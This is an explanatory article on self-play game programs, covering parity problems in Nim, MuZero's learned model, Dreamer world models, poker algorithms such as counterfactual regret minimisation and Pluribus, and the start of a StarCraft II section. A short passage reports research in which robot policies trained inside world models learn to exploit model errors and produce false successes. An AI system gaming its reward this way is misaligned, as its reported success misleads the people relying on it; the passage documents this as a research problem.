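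The rule depends on parity, whether a number is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. Suppose every remaining heap holds a single counter. The player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd. If someone covers one place that may or may not hold a counter, the rest of the board doesn't show who is winning, so seeing most of the board is no more useful than seeing none of it. But a partly covered Go board usually still gives some indication of who is ahead, so a network can make a useful guess after learning only some of the relevant patterns, and improve from there.

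Self-play makes this harder because game results are unreliable labels. Early in training, both sides blunder constantly, and many winning positions are labeled as losses. Similar positions in Go tend to have similar values, which helps the network average out such errors, but in Nim a difference of one counter can reverse the result. In an earlier experiment, Zhou and Riis trained networks to judge the parity of strings of 100 zeros and ones. When more than 5% of the training labels were wrong, the networks did no better than guessing.

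Researchers trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, adding a heap of 11 for the six-heap game and another of 13 for the seven-heap game. With five heaps, the network learned to predict the winner in about 90% of positions. With six it was right just over 60% of the time, and with seven it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even on the five-heap board, the program missed winning moves. Its network gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight. The search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulations. AlphaZero adds random noise in training to prevent the search from neglecting moves in this way.

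Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to check that parity was the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. On the five-heap board, the table was about twice as accurate as the network at choosing moves, but no better at predicting the winner. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which involves no parity. The original type of network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

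The evidence that parity is the main obstacle is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't prove that self-play could never master Nim. The program ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, and its network read the heaps in order although their order makes no difference. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that a more suitable network might do better.

### Average strength and the worst case

These failures arguably have little effect on ordinary play. Dangerous rings seldom appear unless someone sets out to create them, and KataGo still outplays professionals. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, likewise says that the Nim results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go. AlphaZero's designers were aiming for what Zhou and Riis call a champion, a program that can win from the normal starting position, rather than an expert, which finds the best move in any legal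 position.

This is a good defence of KataGo's playing strength, but it doesn't apply to all of the Nim results. On the seven-heap board, the search failed to find a winning move even in the starting position, which appears in every game.

The disagreement is mostly about which measure matters. Win rates and Elo ratings average over the opponents a program meets, while exploitability depends on how it does against the opponent best able to beat it. The average is more useful to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games. The worst case matters more for a program that people have a reason to defeat, because opponents can choose the position and repeat any attack that works. Wang and colleagues worry about similar failures in automated trading and self-driving cars, although they concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

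Ordinary use is also a poor way to find such weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their attacker did. Resistance to a known attack is only slightly better evidence that a program is robust. The May 2023 network won every game against the original attacker, then lost nearly half its games to a retrained one.

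## MuZero: learning the rules from play

AlphaZero used a simulator of the game's rules both to run its training games and to work out the consequences of every move its search considered. In MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, a neural network that learns from play replaces the simulator in the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a step towards tasks such as robotics and industrial control, for which no perfect simulator exists. DeepMind tested MuZero on AlphaZero's three board games and on 57 single-player Atari video games, which award points during play and show the program only the screen.

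### What the search gave up

AlphaZero's tree search used a simulator to calculate the position after each move, list the legal replies and detect the end of the game. MuZero is given the legal moves only for the current position, so its search can try illegal moves deeper in the tree. It rarely does, because such moves never occur in the training games and the network soon learns to give them almost no probability.

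MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game. During training, a finished game keeps the same result whatever move comes next, so the network should learn to keep predicting that result. AlphaZero did not need this because it replaced its estimate with the true result whenever a simulation reached checkmate. MuZero searches using only estimates and gets true results only from the games it actually plays.

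### One move through the networks

Three networks, which train together, replace the simulator:

- The representation network, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a block of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics network, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
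- The prediction network, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives move probabilities and a value, just as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

Here *k* counts the imagined steps from the current position.

Suppose White is considering moving a knight from g1 to f3 in a game of chess. The network *h* takes the last 100 positions and produces s⁰, an 8-by-8 grid with 256 numbers for each square. The network *f* takes s⁰ and gives the knight move a probability of, say, 0.3. If the search selects the move, the program marks g1 and f3 on otherwise blank grids and passes them to *g* together with s⁰. The output is a new hidden state, s¹. The program does all this without moving a knight on a board or checking whether f3 is free.

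Next, *f* takes s¹ and gives probabilities for Black's replies and a value for Black, perhaps -0.10. The search reverses the sign and includes 0.10 in the knight move's average. It also stores s¹, so a later simulation can explore one of Black's replies by running *g* again from there. The search then chooses among moves as AlphaZero's does, apart from small changes to the formula.

In chess the only reward is the final result, so MuZero doesn't predict rewards along the way. In Atari games it does, and the search adds them up. If a line of two actions should earn 10 points and then nothing, and it ends in a state worth 200, the line's value is 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 200, or about 209. (The factor of 0.997 makes later points count slightly less.)

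### How the rules get into the network

For training, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and encodes it with *h*. It then runs *g* five times, using the five moves that actually followed. This is called unrolling the model for K = 5 steps. At the starting position and after each step, the program compares its predictions with the game record. The total loss is

l = Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0 to 5.

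The three terms in the bracket measure the errors in reward, value and policy:

- *u* is the reward that the game really gave at that step.
- *z* is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.
- **π** contains the probabilities that the search produced when the program really was in that position.

The last term discourages large weights, as in AlphaZero.

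Suppose the third of the five moves captures a queen. In the recorded game, the search favours different moves after the capture, and the side that made it usually wins. The networks receive only the earlier position and the list of moves, so *f* can match the record only if *g* has tracked the capture. If it hasn't, the loss is high and training changes *g*. Over millions of such corrections, *g* learns the effects of the rules without being given them.

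MuZero's hidden state needs to contain only what helps to predict rewards, values and good moves, because nothing in the loss compares it with the board. Earlier learned models usually tried to predict the whole screen, which Schrittwieser and colleagues thought wasted the network's capacity on details that may not affect play. MuZero outscored the best of these earlier programs, SimPLe, in all 36 Atari games for which SimPLe had a result. But the hidden state may omit anything that made no difference in the training games, and MuZero produces no predicted picture in which a person could spot the omission.

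### Results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly outperformed it in Go with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero benefits from reusing earlier computation, since each hidden state builds on the one before, whereas AlphaZero's network analyses every position from scratch.

Atari scores vary enormously between games, so researchers usually convert them to a human-normalised score, on which 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scored 1.7, the human 30.5 and MuZero 864. Its normalised score is (864 - 1.7) / (30.5 - 1.7), or about 3,000%. These are the medians over the 57 games:

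| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% |

R2D2 and LASER, the best earlier programs at each amount of practice, did not use a learned model. MuZero failed completely at some games, which the median doesn't show. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where points are rare, while the human tester averaged 4,753. This is probably because the model cannot learn to predict a reward the program has never found, so looking ahead doesn't help the program find it.

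Reanalyze is a version of MuZero that learns more from each stored game. It repeats the search on old positions with the latest network, which usually gives better move probabilities than the original search did. It uses these new probabilities as the policy target in 80% of training updates. Reanalyze also samples each stored position about twice, whereas ordinary MuZero samples about one in ten. The extra computation replaces some new play, but the recorded actions and rewards don't change.

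Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how well the learned model supported longer searches. In Go, they let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it improved as much as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and much longer searches slightly lowered scores. The team suggested that the model may have been less accurate in Atari than in Go. The policy network played well in Atari even with no search.

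### The game was still there

MuZero does without the rules only when it plans. The real game still supplied every training experience and reward, and determined when each game ended. For chess, somebody still had to program the rules, and DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to play training games under them. The 20 billion frames used for each Atari game amount to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. MuZero could get this much practice only because an emulated console takes little computing power to run and restart.

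In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, David Silver pointed out that nobody gives us a rulebook for the real world. MuZero addresses that problem, but robots also practise slowly and can break things, and a learned model doesn't remove this difficulty if it needs billions of real steps to become accurate. The 2019 version also predicted a single outcome for each action, which rules out games with dice, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that it does not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

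### What the model had learned

MuZero's scores show that the whole program works, but not how good its model is. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested the model separately. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 copies on Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for many sequences of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

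MuZero's predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect, but the errors grew with every further step, even within the number of steps used in training. They were also larger for actions the program was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training was very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies the program learned later.

To see whether the model could guide a search by itself, He and colleagues removed the policy network's suggestions and the value network's estimates. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it had some success, but far less than the same search with the exact rules. Restoring the policy network's suggestions helped, partly because they kept the search on familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

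MuZero's model is least reliable for unusual moves, which weakens one of the main arguments for search. AlphaZero can discover that its network has underrated such a move because its simulator is accurate for those moves too. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model may help mainly by providing a richer way to represent policies and values, rather than by letting the program look ahead. Their tests didn't include board games, though, and the results with longer searches in Go suggest that the model is much better there.

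Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found a similar divide in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures, and trained small versions of MuZero on two board games and three Atari games. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, the decoder reproduced small moving objects worst, and it missed the ball in Breakout even without any imagined steps. Training the decoder also shaped the hidden states, so those of an ordinary MuZero may retain less of the picture.

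Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strong play despite these errors to its search, which averages the model's estimates. Averaging helps only when the errors cancel out. In Go, the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an average over 15 or 30 successive states was more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, the errors were consistently in one direction, and averaging made no difference. With more simulations per move, the programs for Go and Gomoku kept getting stronger, but those for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got worse after several thousand.

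### A first job outside games

The first practical use of MuZero was in video compression. An encoder, the program that compresses a video, has to decide how coarsely to store each frame. A finer setting gives a better picture but uses more data, so using too much on a quiet opening leaves too little for the action later. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) had MuZero choose this setting, a whole number from 0 to 255, for every frame, aiming for the best picture within a given file size.

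This task has no opponent and no natural win or loss, because some videos are much harder to compress than others. The team therefore kept a running average of the program's past results for each combination of video and size limit. If both the new attempt and the average were within the limit, the program earned +1 for a better picture than the average and -1 for a worse one. Otherwise, the reward depended on which exceeded the limit by less. The program's past results serve as an opponent near its current level, as a copy does in self-play.

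On 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero needed on average 6.28% less data than the encoder's standard method for the same picture quality. According to The Decoder, DeepMind reported a smaller average saving of 4% in actual use, on a portion of YouTube's videos. Zhernov told Fortune (2022) that the result was "one tiny step into the real world."

Video encoding was an easy real-world task for MuZero because it had most of the advantages of games. The encoder is itself software, so it ran every training attempt exactly, measured the result and could start again at once.

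### Practising inside the model

MuZero uses its model to choose actions in the real game. Other programs train their policy inside a model, called a world model, which replaces the environment for much or all of the practice. The best-known are the Dreamer programs, whose models learn mainly by predicting what the program will observe next. Unlike MuZero's, these models can therefore learn a great deal from experience without rewards.

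The third Dreamer still gathered its own experience. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Every copy the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps in the real game, or about 1,400 hours of play. Diamonds are a popular test because a player must first make a long series of tools, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

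Dreamer 4 did the reverse, using human recordings and no practice in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions, using 2,541 hours of recorded play.
2. The program learned to imitate the players and to predict when they had completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool.
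3. Starting from recorded situations, the policy practised inside the world model. The predicted task completions served as rewards, and a penalty kept the policy close to the imitation policy.

The team then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. A policy that imitated the same recordings, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the model therefore improved on imitation, and the advantage was larger for the harder items. But 0.7% is only about seven episodes, and the team had supplied the order in which to attempt the tasks.

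Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which soon filled the scene with structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change by themselves.

The main difficulty is that small mistakes build up, because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. If every frame had a 1% chance of introducing a serious mistake, about 60% of imagined sequences would still be sound after 50 frames, but only 13% after 200. *Looped World Models* (2026) calls this a persistent challenge from MuZero to Dreamer and describes the growth in error as exponential. However, Guei and colleagues found that some of MuZero's errors levelled off. In a comparison of models for robot tasks,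 *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) shows one whose predictions differed substantially from the real recordings from step 50 and were severely corrupted by step 100.

Training can make these errors more harmful, because it reinforces whatever behavior earns reward in the model. *WoVR* (2026) describes long imagined sequences in which a robot appears to complete a task that it would fail in reality. A policy trained on them learns to produce the false success.

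Dreamer 4 counters the build-up of errors by adding a little noise to past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. Another remedy is to keep imagined sequences short and start them from real situations. MBPO, an earlier method described in the survey *World Models* (2026), began with single steps and gradually lengthened its sequences to 25 steps. *WoVR* starts its sequences near the critical moments of a task, such as when the robot touches an object.

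Short sequences, however, may stop before any reward arrives. In the robot experiments of *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, longer sequences produced better policies within the range tested, possibly because more of the sequences reached a success. The best length therefore depends on how quickly a particular model's predictions become inaccurate.

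As a policy improves, it reaches situations missing from the original data, much as He and colleagues found with MuZero's early models. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that addresses this by feeding the updated policy's attempts back into the model. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise recommends collecting new real data and testing policies on physical machines, because a high reward inside the model may only mean that the policy has found an error in the model.

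## Poker: learning when cards are hidden

AlphaZero's method works in chess and Go, where both players see the whole position, but it fails in poker because players hold cards that their opponents can't see. Poker otherwise suits self-play well, because a computer can run the rules exactly, deal a new hand with very little computation and count the chips at the end. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published four programs that beat professionals, all using a learning rule that AlphaZero doesn't use.

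### Why a bet has no fixed value

In an invented game, Ann and Bob compete for a pot of 100 chips. Ann is equally likely to draw the best card or the worst, and Bob holds a card in between. Ann can check, in which case they compare cards and the higher card wins the pot, or she can bet 100 chips. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 100 chips of his own, and then they compare cards.

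Ann should always bet with the best card. A bet with the worst card is a bluff, which wins her the 100 chips in the pot if Bob folds and loses her 100 if he calls. Bob risks 100 chips to win 200 when he calls, so he profits on average if more than a third of Ann's bets are bluffs. That happens when she bluffs more than half the time she holds the worst card.

| How often Ann bluffs with the worst card | Bob's best reply | Value of a bluff | Ann's average per deal |
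|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | +100 | 50 |
| Half the time | Either | 0, if Bob calls half the time | 75 |
| Always | Call | -100 | 50 |

The same bet with the same card can be worth anything from +100 to -100, depending on how often Ann makes it. How she should play her worst card also depends on how she plays her best one, even though she never holds both at the same time. AlphaZero's network gives each position a single value, but no single value would be right here.

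Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret. A search that assumes the opponent will reply with the equilibrium strategy values all three choices at zero, so always playing rock looks as good as mixing, even though the opponent could switch to paper and win. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium becomes 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, but each choice is still worth zero, so the search can't derive these percentages from the values.

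### Regret matching

The poker programs therefore needed a rule that learns how often to take each action. Regret matching does this by comparing what a player earned with what each alternative would have earned. After T rounds, the total regret for action *a* is

R(a) = Σ [u_t(a) - u_t], summed over t = 1 to T,

where u_t(a) is what *a* would have earned in round *t* and u_t is what the player did earn. In the next round, the player chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret:

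p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0), summed over all actions b.

If no regret is positive, all actions get the same probability.

Suppose a program plays rock in the first round and loses to paper, earning -1.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have earned | -1 | 0 | +1 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Next policy | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If it then plays scissors and loses to rock, the second round adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next policy is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

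The policy may keep swinging throughout training, but the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, this brings the players' average strategies towards equilibrium. Suppose the first player earns *u* per round on average, and neither player has an average regret above a small number ε. Then no fixed strategy could have earned the first player more than *u* + ε per round against the second player's average strategy. Likewise, the first player's average strategy earns at least *u* - ε per round against any strategy of the second player. Each player's average strategy therefore guarantees a result within 2ε of the best that player could guarantee.

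### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A hand of poker involves several decisions, and the player makes each one without knowing the opponent's cards. Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, applies regret matching separately at every decision point. A decision point *I* consists of everything the player can see, which in poker means their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. It covers many possible situations *h*, one for each hand the opponent might hold. The counterfactual value of action *a* at that point is

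v(I, a) = Σ P(h) × u(h, a), summed over all h in I.

P(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's current strategy lead to *h*. The other factor, u(h, a), is the expected result if the player takes action *a* and both sides then follow their current strategies. The formula leaves out the probability that the player's own choices lead to *I*, as if the player had set out to get there, which is why the value is called counterfactual. If σ(I, b) is the current probability of action *b*, the regret from one round is

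r(I, a) = v(I, a) - Σ σ(I, b) × v(I, b), summed over all actions b.

CFR adds up these regrets over all rounds and sets the next policy by regret matching.

Suppose Ann bluffs half the time when she draws the worst card, and Bob calls a quarter of the time. A bluff then earns 0.75 × 100 - 0.25 × 100 = 50 on average, and checking earns nothing. She draws the worst card half the time, so the counterfactual values are 25 for bluffing and 0 for checking, and her current mixture is worth 12.5. Her regret is +12.5 for bluffing and -12.5 for checking. If this is the first round, she'll always bluff with that card in the next one. Bob then starts to regret his folds and calls more often, which makes bluffing worse for Ann. Over many rounds, her average bluffing rate and his average calling rate both approach one half.

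CFR depends on self-play because these calculations require knowing the opponent's strategy. When the program plays a copy of itself, it can return to any decision in a finished hand, try another action and work out what would have followed. Records of human play don't show how the opponent would have answered a different bet.

Simulating every possible hand in each round would take too long, so the large programs simulate only a sample. Pluribus, the six-player program, also gives early rounds less weight because they contain mostly random play. After 1,000 rounds, the first round's influence falls to one part in 1,000 in ordinary CFR, but to about one part in 500,000 with Pluribus's weighting.

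### A game too large to solve

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. There are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible private hands. With two players and fixed bet sizes, the game has roughly 10^13 decision points, and by 2015 researchers had essentially solved it with a form of CFR. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than 10^160 decision points.

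Earlier no-limit programs solved a simplified game that treated similar hands and bets as identical. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) estimate that this reduced the game to about 10^14 situations, and they describe how much it weakened play. Researchers tested four such programs with local best response, a simple method of searching for profitable replies to a known strategy. All four lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is a compulsory bet made at the start of a hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, and professionals consider a margin of 0.05 sizable.

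Each of the four programs that beat professionals replaced much of this simplification with calculations during play. The winning margins below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, plus or minus one standard error.

| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus | ReBeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Players at the table | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Human opponents | 33 professionals | 4 two-player specialists | 13 professionals, five at a time | 1 two-player specialist |
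| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| Margin | 486 ± 20 | 147 ± 39 | 48 ± 25 | 165 ± 69 |
| Computation for training | 1.5 million core-hours, half a GPU-year | 15 to 19 million core-hours | 12,400 core-hours | Up to 1,024 GPUs at a time |

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

DeepStack, from a team in Canada and the Czech Republic, works out a new strategy every time it acts. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. The network's inputs include the public cards, the size of the pot and a probability for each hand that either player might hold, and it outputs a value for every possible hand. To train it, Moravčík and colleagues generated millions of random poker situations and solved them approximately with CFR. The finished program took about three seconds per action on a single graphics card.

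Before play began, Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, calculated a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. Brown and Sandholm call this strategy the blueprint in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. During each hand, starting no later than the third betting round, the program solved the rest of the hand in much finer detail.

The new solution had to fit the blueprint, because an opponent might not have played earlier rounds as the program assumed. For every hand, Libratus let the simulated opponent choose between taking what the hand was worth under the blueprint and playing on against the new strategy. The opponent would play on with any hand that was worth more against the new strategy, so the calculation avoided strategies that made some hand worth much more. In one small version of poker, solving the end of the game without this safeguard raised exploitability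 from 41 to 397, while solving it with the safeguard lowered exploitability to about 10.

These calculations account for much of Libratus's strength. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, but the complete Libratus won by 63 ± 28 (both ranges are 95% intervals).

DeepStack beat humans by a larger margin than Libratus did, but that doesn't mean it was the better program. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in two-player poker. Only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, and only the top three won prizes. Libratus's four opponents were specialists who played for 20 days and shared $200,000, partly according to their results. Libratus beat all four, often with "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which Dharna and colleagues say were not then part of top-level play.

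### What the programs took from humans

None of the four programs studied human hands, but their designers supplied some knowledge of poker. ReBeL considered at most nine actions at a time, based on typical bet sizes, and the random pots in DeepStack's training resembled those of older programs. Libratus took many of its bet sizes from earlier computer champions.

Libratus also used its human opponents' bets to improve its blueprint during the match. Each night it picked bet sizes that they had used often and that the blueprint handled poorly, then calculated replies through self-play and added them to the blueprint.

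Libratus needed a supercomputer, which the Pittsburgh centre PSC provided. PSC's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six* puts Libratus's training at about 15 million core-hours, while another PSC account gives 19 million. Pluribus needed less than a thousandth of either figure. Its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm put the price of renting that computing at about $144, which covers one training run but not the research behind it. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors, whereas AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol.

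Pluribus needed little computing power because it followed its coarse blueprint strategy only in the first betting round and usually calculated a finer one after that. During training, it also skipped very unpromising actions 95% of the time.

### Exact results, mostly luck

The winner of a poker hand is always clear, but a single hand is weak evidence of who played better. Even after 44,852 hands, DeepStack's unadjusted margin over the professionals was 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95% interval of ±220. This implies that the result of a single hand typically varied by about 24 big blinds, nearly 500 times the margin of 50 thousandths that professionals consider sizable. At that level of noise, it would take almost 100,000 hands to distinguish a margin of 150 thousandths from luck, and about 870,000 for a margin of 50.

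Moravčík and colleagues reduced the noise with AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result was due to luck and subtracts it. Suppose DeepStack's position is worth 2 big blinds on average before the last public card, and the card raises this to 10. AIVAT subtracts 8 from DeepStack's result. These corrections average zero over all the cards that could have appeared, so they favour neither side even if the estimates are poor. AIVAT makes similar corrections for the program's own random choices, but not for the humans' choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

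The adjusted margin was 486 ± 40. The adjustment made the interval 5.5 times narrower, which would otherwise have taken about 30 times as many hands. Martin Sturc, the best-placed professional, beat DeepStack by 515 per hand over 3,000 hands. After the adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of him by 70 ± 119, so the match didn't establish which of them was better.

The same luck affects training. CFR removes some of it by comparing different actions with the same cards. A lucky deal tends to raise the value of every action, so much of the luck cancels out when the program subtracts one value from another. The rest averages out over the enormous number of hands the program can play against itself.

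### Six players without a guarantee

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six players, where the minimax guarantee no longer applies. Its search avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem by letting every player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others lean towards folding, calling or raising. A one-sided plan, such as always playing rock, scores poorly because the simulated opponents can switch to a strategy that beats it. Before acting, Pluribus also works out how it would play every hand it could hold, because its opponents would learn to fold if it bet only with the best hand.

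The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Its margin of 48 has a standard error of 25 after adjustment for luck, so a two-sided 95% confidence interval would just include zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning and got a p-value of 0.028. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 ± 15. Together, the two results make a fairly strong case. Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, says the first margin would be worth about $5 per hand at a dollar per chip.

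Pluribus's style partly matched that of professionals. Early in training it tried limping, which means calling the big blind instead of raising or folding, but it gradually stopped doing this except in the one seat where calling costs less. However, it made far more "donk bets" than humans do. A player makes a donk bet by betting at the start of a round after ending the previous one with a call, which is conventionally considered a mistake.

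With more than two players, CFR still keeps average regret low, and it eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the others do. But low regret against copies of itself in training doesn't guarantee a good result against other players, who may follow different conventions. In an example from Brown and Sandholm, each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be far from the rest. If the players aim for different arrangements, they end up badly spaced.

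Poker probably gives players less need to coordinate than Diplomacy does. Most players usually fold early, and the last two compete for the pot much as they would in a two-player game. The rules also forbid players from working together, and the professionals knew each other only by aliases. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how Pluribus would do if several opponents cooperated against it. In Diplomacy, where players depend on alliances, self-play alone failed against people.

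It is also unclear how Pluribus would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Its results stayed fairly steady over 10,000 hands, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the humans found no weakness to exploit. But years of human play had not exposed KataGo's weakness either. DeepStack passed a somewhat harder test, since local best response lost to it by at least 350 in every setting, though a more elaborate attack might still succeed.

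### ReBeL: back to AlphaZero's loop

ReBeL, from Facebook, combines self-play and search in training much as AlphaZero does. Brown and colleagues explain how with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards, which only a referee sees. On each turn, the player announces their probabilities of folding, calling or raising with each possible card. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for it. Everyone can then update the probability that the player holds each card. If a player would raise four times as often with an ace as with a king, a raise quadruples the odds of an ace relative to a king.

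If both players know each other's strategies, this game is strategically the same as the original. The players' knowledge now consists of public information and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, a position described this way has a single value, so a network can learn it. ReBeL solves a small part of the game with CFR, uses the result to train its value network, moves on to a later position and repeats. The finished program uses the strategies from a randomly chosen round of its own calculation, so a human opponent doesn't need to announce one. Brown and colleagues prove that this is safe on average if the network is accurate enough.

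They also tested whether self-play was necessary. In a reduced form of hold'em, a network trained on situations from self-play reached low exploitability, while one trained on random situations learned nothing useful. DeepStack had been trained successfully on random situations, but it relied on hand-made features and on knowledge of which situations were likely. Self-play concentrates practice on situations that competent players reach, which also left the gaps in KataGo's training. ReBeL makes one side act at random some of the time so that it practises in a wider range of situations.

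The evidence that ReBeL can beat humans is thin. It played only one, Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus. It beat him by 165, which is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. It also beat two former computer champions, by 45 ± 5 and 9 ± 4.

ReBeL needs a probability for every hand that each player might hold. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands, so ReBeL needs about 2,650 numbers, which a network can easily handle. DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus also work through the possible hands, sometimes in groups. A bridge player could hold any of about 635 billion hands, far too many to list. Brown and colleagues say that ReBeL can't handle Recon Chess, a form of chess in which players see little of each other's positions, for this reason. Stratego, in which both players conceal the identities of all their pieces, also has too many possibilities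 for ReBeL to list.

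## StarCraft II: human replays and a league of opponents

The poker programs handle hidden cards by considering the hands an opponent might hold. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an opponent's hidden army could take too many forms for any program to list. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, and according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020) it did so without any search. It learned from nearly a million recorded human games and from playing opponents trained only to expose its weaknesses.

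### Why self-play struggles here

Two players each pick one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Each player begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Since one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent, but getting close to one is very difficult.

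Players see only what is near their own units, so they have to send scouts. They also act at the same time. A command specifies what to do, which units should do it and where, so there are about 10^26 possible choices at each step, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of commands, with a single result at the end. Strategies also beat one another in circles, because every type of army has some other type that counters it.

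The number of possible commands makes it hard for a program to start learning. TD-Gammon could learn from random moves because random backgammon eventually produces a winner. In StarCraft, a player has to gather resources, construct the right buildings in the right order, train soldiers and find the enemy. Suppose an opening needs ten correct choices in a row and random play gets each one right one time in 20. Random play would then complete the opening about once in 10 trillion attempts. An attempt that gets halfway usually earns nothing, so the result doesn't show which choices were right.

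A program that already plays reasonably well can get stuck too. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of one that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well.

### Starting from human games

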